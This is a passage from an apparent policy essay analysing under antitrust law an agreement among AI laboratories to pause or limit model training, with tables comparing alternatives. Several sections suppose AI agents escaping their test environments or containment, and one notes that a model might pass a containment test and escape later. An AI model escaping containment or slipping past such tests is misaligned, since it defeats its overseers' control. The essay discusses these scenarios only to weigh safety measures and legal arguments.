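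The six-month length is also hard to justify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laboratory has a 4 percent chance of a serious escape while it trains its next model, and that repairing known faults would cut this to 1 percent. A laboratory that stops for two weeks in February to make the repairs and then trains its model has a 1 percent chance of an escape, and so does one that makes the same repairs but waits until August to train. The longer pause delays the remaining risk without reducing it, unless researchers use the extra months to find faults they would otherwise have missed.

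The signatories would argue that competition forces each of them to restart before it has finished the repairs. Company documents give this some support. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors in its stock market prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A company has little reason to invent such a warning for an antitrust case.

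But the subscribers could show that companies do slow down alone. In the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic undertook its six-week delay "proactively", not after an incident, and that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. The company could also afford to wait, having just raised $81 billion in its share offering, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products".

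The *Buist* plaintiffs have already prepared for this argument. They object to companies agreeing to slow their progress for safety, which they call a "shortcut". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company that decides to slow its own progress for that reason.

| Alternative | How effective | Cost | How much less restrictive | Who must prove it | Likely result |
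|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory stops its own unsafe models until it repairs them | Probably as good (J), and OpenAI resumed training after 11 days in September (M) | Some lost ground to rivals (J) | Much less, because there is no agreement (L) | Subscribers (L) | Subscribers probably win (J) |
| Sharing incidents and joint testing | Helps prevent a repeat of any accident that a company reports (J) | Small, if companies keep their release plans secret (J) | Much less, because training continues (J) | Subscribers (L) | Strengthens the case for separate stops (J) |
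| A minimum containment standard | Makes a careless signatory improve (J) | About 20 percent more computing for monitored models, if OpenAI's estimate is typical (M) | Laboratories that meet the standard keep training (J) | Subscribers (L) | Subscribers probably win (J) |
| A law requiring safety checks before training | Good if an agency enforces it (J) | A long wait for Congress (J) | Safe models can proceed (J) | Subscribers (L) | Fails for now (J) |

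The signatories might make a stronger argument, that each can control its own laboratory but not a rival's. If one of the four is careless and would stop only as part of a group, the agreement prevents accidents that separate policies would not. The signatories would need evidence about that company, which it might not want disclosed in court. Even then, a shared minimum standard for containment could make that company improve without stopping the other three for six months.

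Outsiders cannot undo the benefit of Version B, and subscribers share in it because they get safer agents. Version B would therefore have a better chance than Version A at the second step, but it would probably fail at the third because the companies can get nearly all the benefit by acting alone.

### Version C: stopping one activity after a failed test

The signatories now tear up the six-month contract and write a narrower one. They agree to let an independent tester examine their unreleased models, on these terms:

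- If a model escapes from its test environment, its developer stops training it to use computer code and network tools. The other signatories stop the same kind of training on models of similar ability.
- Each laboratory restarts when the tester finds that its own model is properly contained. The duty to rivals ends after 60 days in any case.
- The duty also ends if the tester finds that an outsider's released model has overtaken the signatories' best.
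- All other training, research and sales continue.

Felstead quotes Anthropic's June statement that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The invented six-month contract had only a start date and an end date. In Version C, the tester decides when the stop begins and ends. This avoids a weakness that Tech Trenches sees in Anthropic's recent delay, where the company alone decides when it is satisfied.

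The signatories want to prevent a fault in one laboratory from causing an accident in another. They also want laboratories to report their faults, and a laboratory is more likely to do so if its rivals cannot race ahead as soon as they hear the news. The signatories can therefore argue that the pause is ancillary to joint testing. In *Alston*, as excerpted by IPWatchdog (2021), the Supreme Court observed that college sport could continue without the disputed limits on athletes' benefits ("the games go on"). A judge might similarly ask whether the testing would continue without the pause. The signatories' best evidence would be that an earlier attempt to test unreleased models failed because a laboratory feared falling behind.

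The stop is also short enough to hold when non-signatories are close behind. Suppose the suspended training accounts for half of the signatories' progress, and the American company is two months behind. A full 60-day stop would shorten the signatories' lead by about one month, so they would still be a month ahead when it ended. Two full stops in a year would use up the lead, and a third would probably end early for all signatories.

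If an outsider overtakes the signatories, their own agents become no less likely to escape, so the release clause would defeat the purpose of the test if it let the laboratory with the failed model restart it. The contract should therefore release the companies only from their promises to one another. The laboratory with the unsafe model can keep it switched off under its own policy, which needs no agreement with anyone.

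| Alternative | How effective | Cost | How much less restrictive | Who must prove it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory with the failed model stops alone and tells nobody | Leaves the same fault in other laboratories (J) | The laboratory loses ground during repairs (J) | Much less, because there is no agreement (L) | Subscribers (L) | Fails (J) |
| The tester warns the other laboratories, and each decides what to do | Nearly as good if they act on the warning (J) | The laboratory with the failed model may lose ground (J) | Three laboratories can continue (J) | Signatories, to show that the stop is ancillary, and subscribers at the third step (L) | Could go either way (J) |
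| The same contract with a 45-day limit | Nearly the same if most repairs are as quick as OpenAI's 11 days (J) | Small (J) | Only slightly (J) | Subscribers (L) | Fails, because the difference is not substantial (L) |
| A law that lets an agency block unsafe models | Better, because it binds American outsiders too (J) | A long wait for Congress (J) | Similar (J) | Subscribers (L) | Fails while no such law exists (J) |

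The subscribers' best alternative is a warning without a duty to stop, because a laboratory that receives a warning has good reason to check its own systems. The signatories would need examples of a company ignoring a warning, or hiding a fault because reporting it was too costly, and they might not have any when they first sign. They could start with warnings alone and add the duty to stop only if the warnings failed. They would then have evidence that the alternative had been tried and was inadequate.

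Version C has the best chance of the three, but it is still an agreement among rivals to stop some of their work. The American Antitrust Institute would apply quick-look review, a shortened rule of reason in which the signatories must justify an obviously restrictive agreement before the subscribers have to prove any harm. thezvi also doubts that tests of AI models have any "teeth". If a model can pass the containment test and escape a month later, Version C restricts competition without making anyone much safer.

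### The records a court would want

In all three versions the signatories have to prove the benefit, largely with evidence that only they have. The American Antitrust Institute adds that they must prove their justification isn't a pretext. The danger may be easy to establish, because even Nick Rowley, the *Buist* plaintiffs' lead lawyer, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety, according to Huamani. It is harder to show that the danger was the reason for this agreement. Records from before the signing are much more persuasive than explanations lawyers write after the lawsuit is filed.

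| Record | It helps if | It hurts if |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Each company approved the same dated statement, with a measure that could show failure | The companies gave different reasons, or changed them after the lawsuit |
| Lag estimates | They name the nearest outsider, give a range, and treat hacking separately from general ability | The safety team and the sales team used different figures for the same model |
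| Rejected alternatives | The file explains what each would have achieved and why it fell short | The only alternative in the file is doing nothing, or the reasons mention market share |
| The exit rule | An outsider applies a fixed test by a fixed date | The signatories can extend the pause whenever they like |
| Repair logs | They show how long containment work takes | The work ended in March and the pause continued until July |
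| Minutes of joint meetings | They cover faults, tests and repairs | They cover prices, release dates or training budgets |

Lag estimates are meant to reduce the pause's antitrust risk, but producing them can add to it. An accurate estimate depends on information about unreleased models, and Mondaq treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment as more competitively sensitive than sharing security flaws. To limit the risk, each company could send its data to an outside expert, who would tell the group only the resulting range. Estimates based on public information are safer still, although they may miss several months of undisclosed progress.

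The signatories also need to keep their documents consistent. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic first described its pretraining delay to investors as a business risk and later to the public as safety leadership. Both descriptions can be true, and a judge would probably accept that. A bigger problem would arise if a signatory had two safety policies with different thresholds, because the subscribers would ask which one the company was following when it agreed to stop. thezvi says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California law alongside its own scaling policy, and he thinks the company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

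A company could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before carrying out its plan. Version C is specific enough to submit. Submitting Version A would mainly give the department a written description of an output limit.

### Four errors

Suppose the signatories go to trial with Version A. The subscribers show that the American company cuts the delay from six months to two, and the signatories respond that their real concern was their own agents. When the subscribers then propose separate company policies, the signatories object that these would not delay the world's best model, which is the goal they have just abandoned. By switching goals, they claim a benefit that outsiders cannot undo but use a different benefit to argue that an agreement is necessary. They may defend the pause with both goals, but they have to compare it with the alternatives for each goal separately.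 Subscribers can make the same mistake if they attack the pause as a way to delay the world and then offer an alternative that only prevents accidents.

The signatories' expert witnesses could easily contradict each other about the non-signatories without noticing. Their economist might tell the judge that customers can switch to the American company's equally good model tomorrow. Their safety expert might testify that the same company is five months behind, so the pause delays dangerous capability by five months. Both can be right only if the company's model, like Kimi K3, is strong in general use but weak at hacking.

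The pause should also be compared with what would probably have happened without it, rather than with inaction. The American Antitrust Institute endorses this baseline, which the old guidelines describe as what "likely would prevail in the absence of the relevant agreement". It includes repairs and delays that the companies would have chosen for themselves. In Version B, an expert could truthfully say that the signatories' chance of an escape during training fell from 4 percent to 1 percent, but if each company would have made the same repairs alone, the chance would have been 1 percent without the agreement. The baseline excludes a perfect federal law that Congress shows no sign of passing, so subscribers can't measure harm against one.

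A judge should not require the least restrictive means in Version C. Subscribers with few other objections to it might argue that 50 days would do instead of 60, or that the tester should let one more kind of training continue. The Congressional Research Service's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) explains that the lower courts had found the NCAA's rules "more restrictive than necessary". Read literally, that phrase would condemn a contract for being ten days too long, but the Supreme Court rejected so strict a standard. The signatories can't use the same answer in Version A, where a two-month pause might achieve as much as a six-month one.
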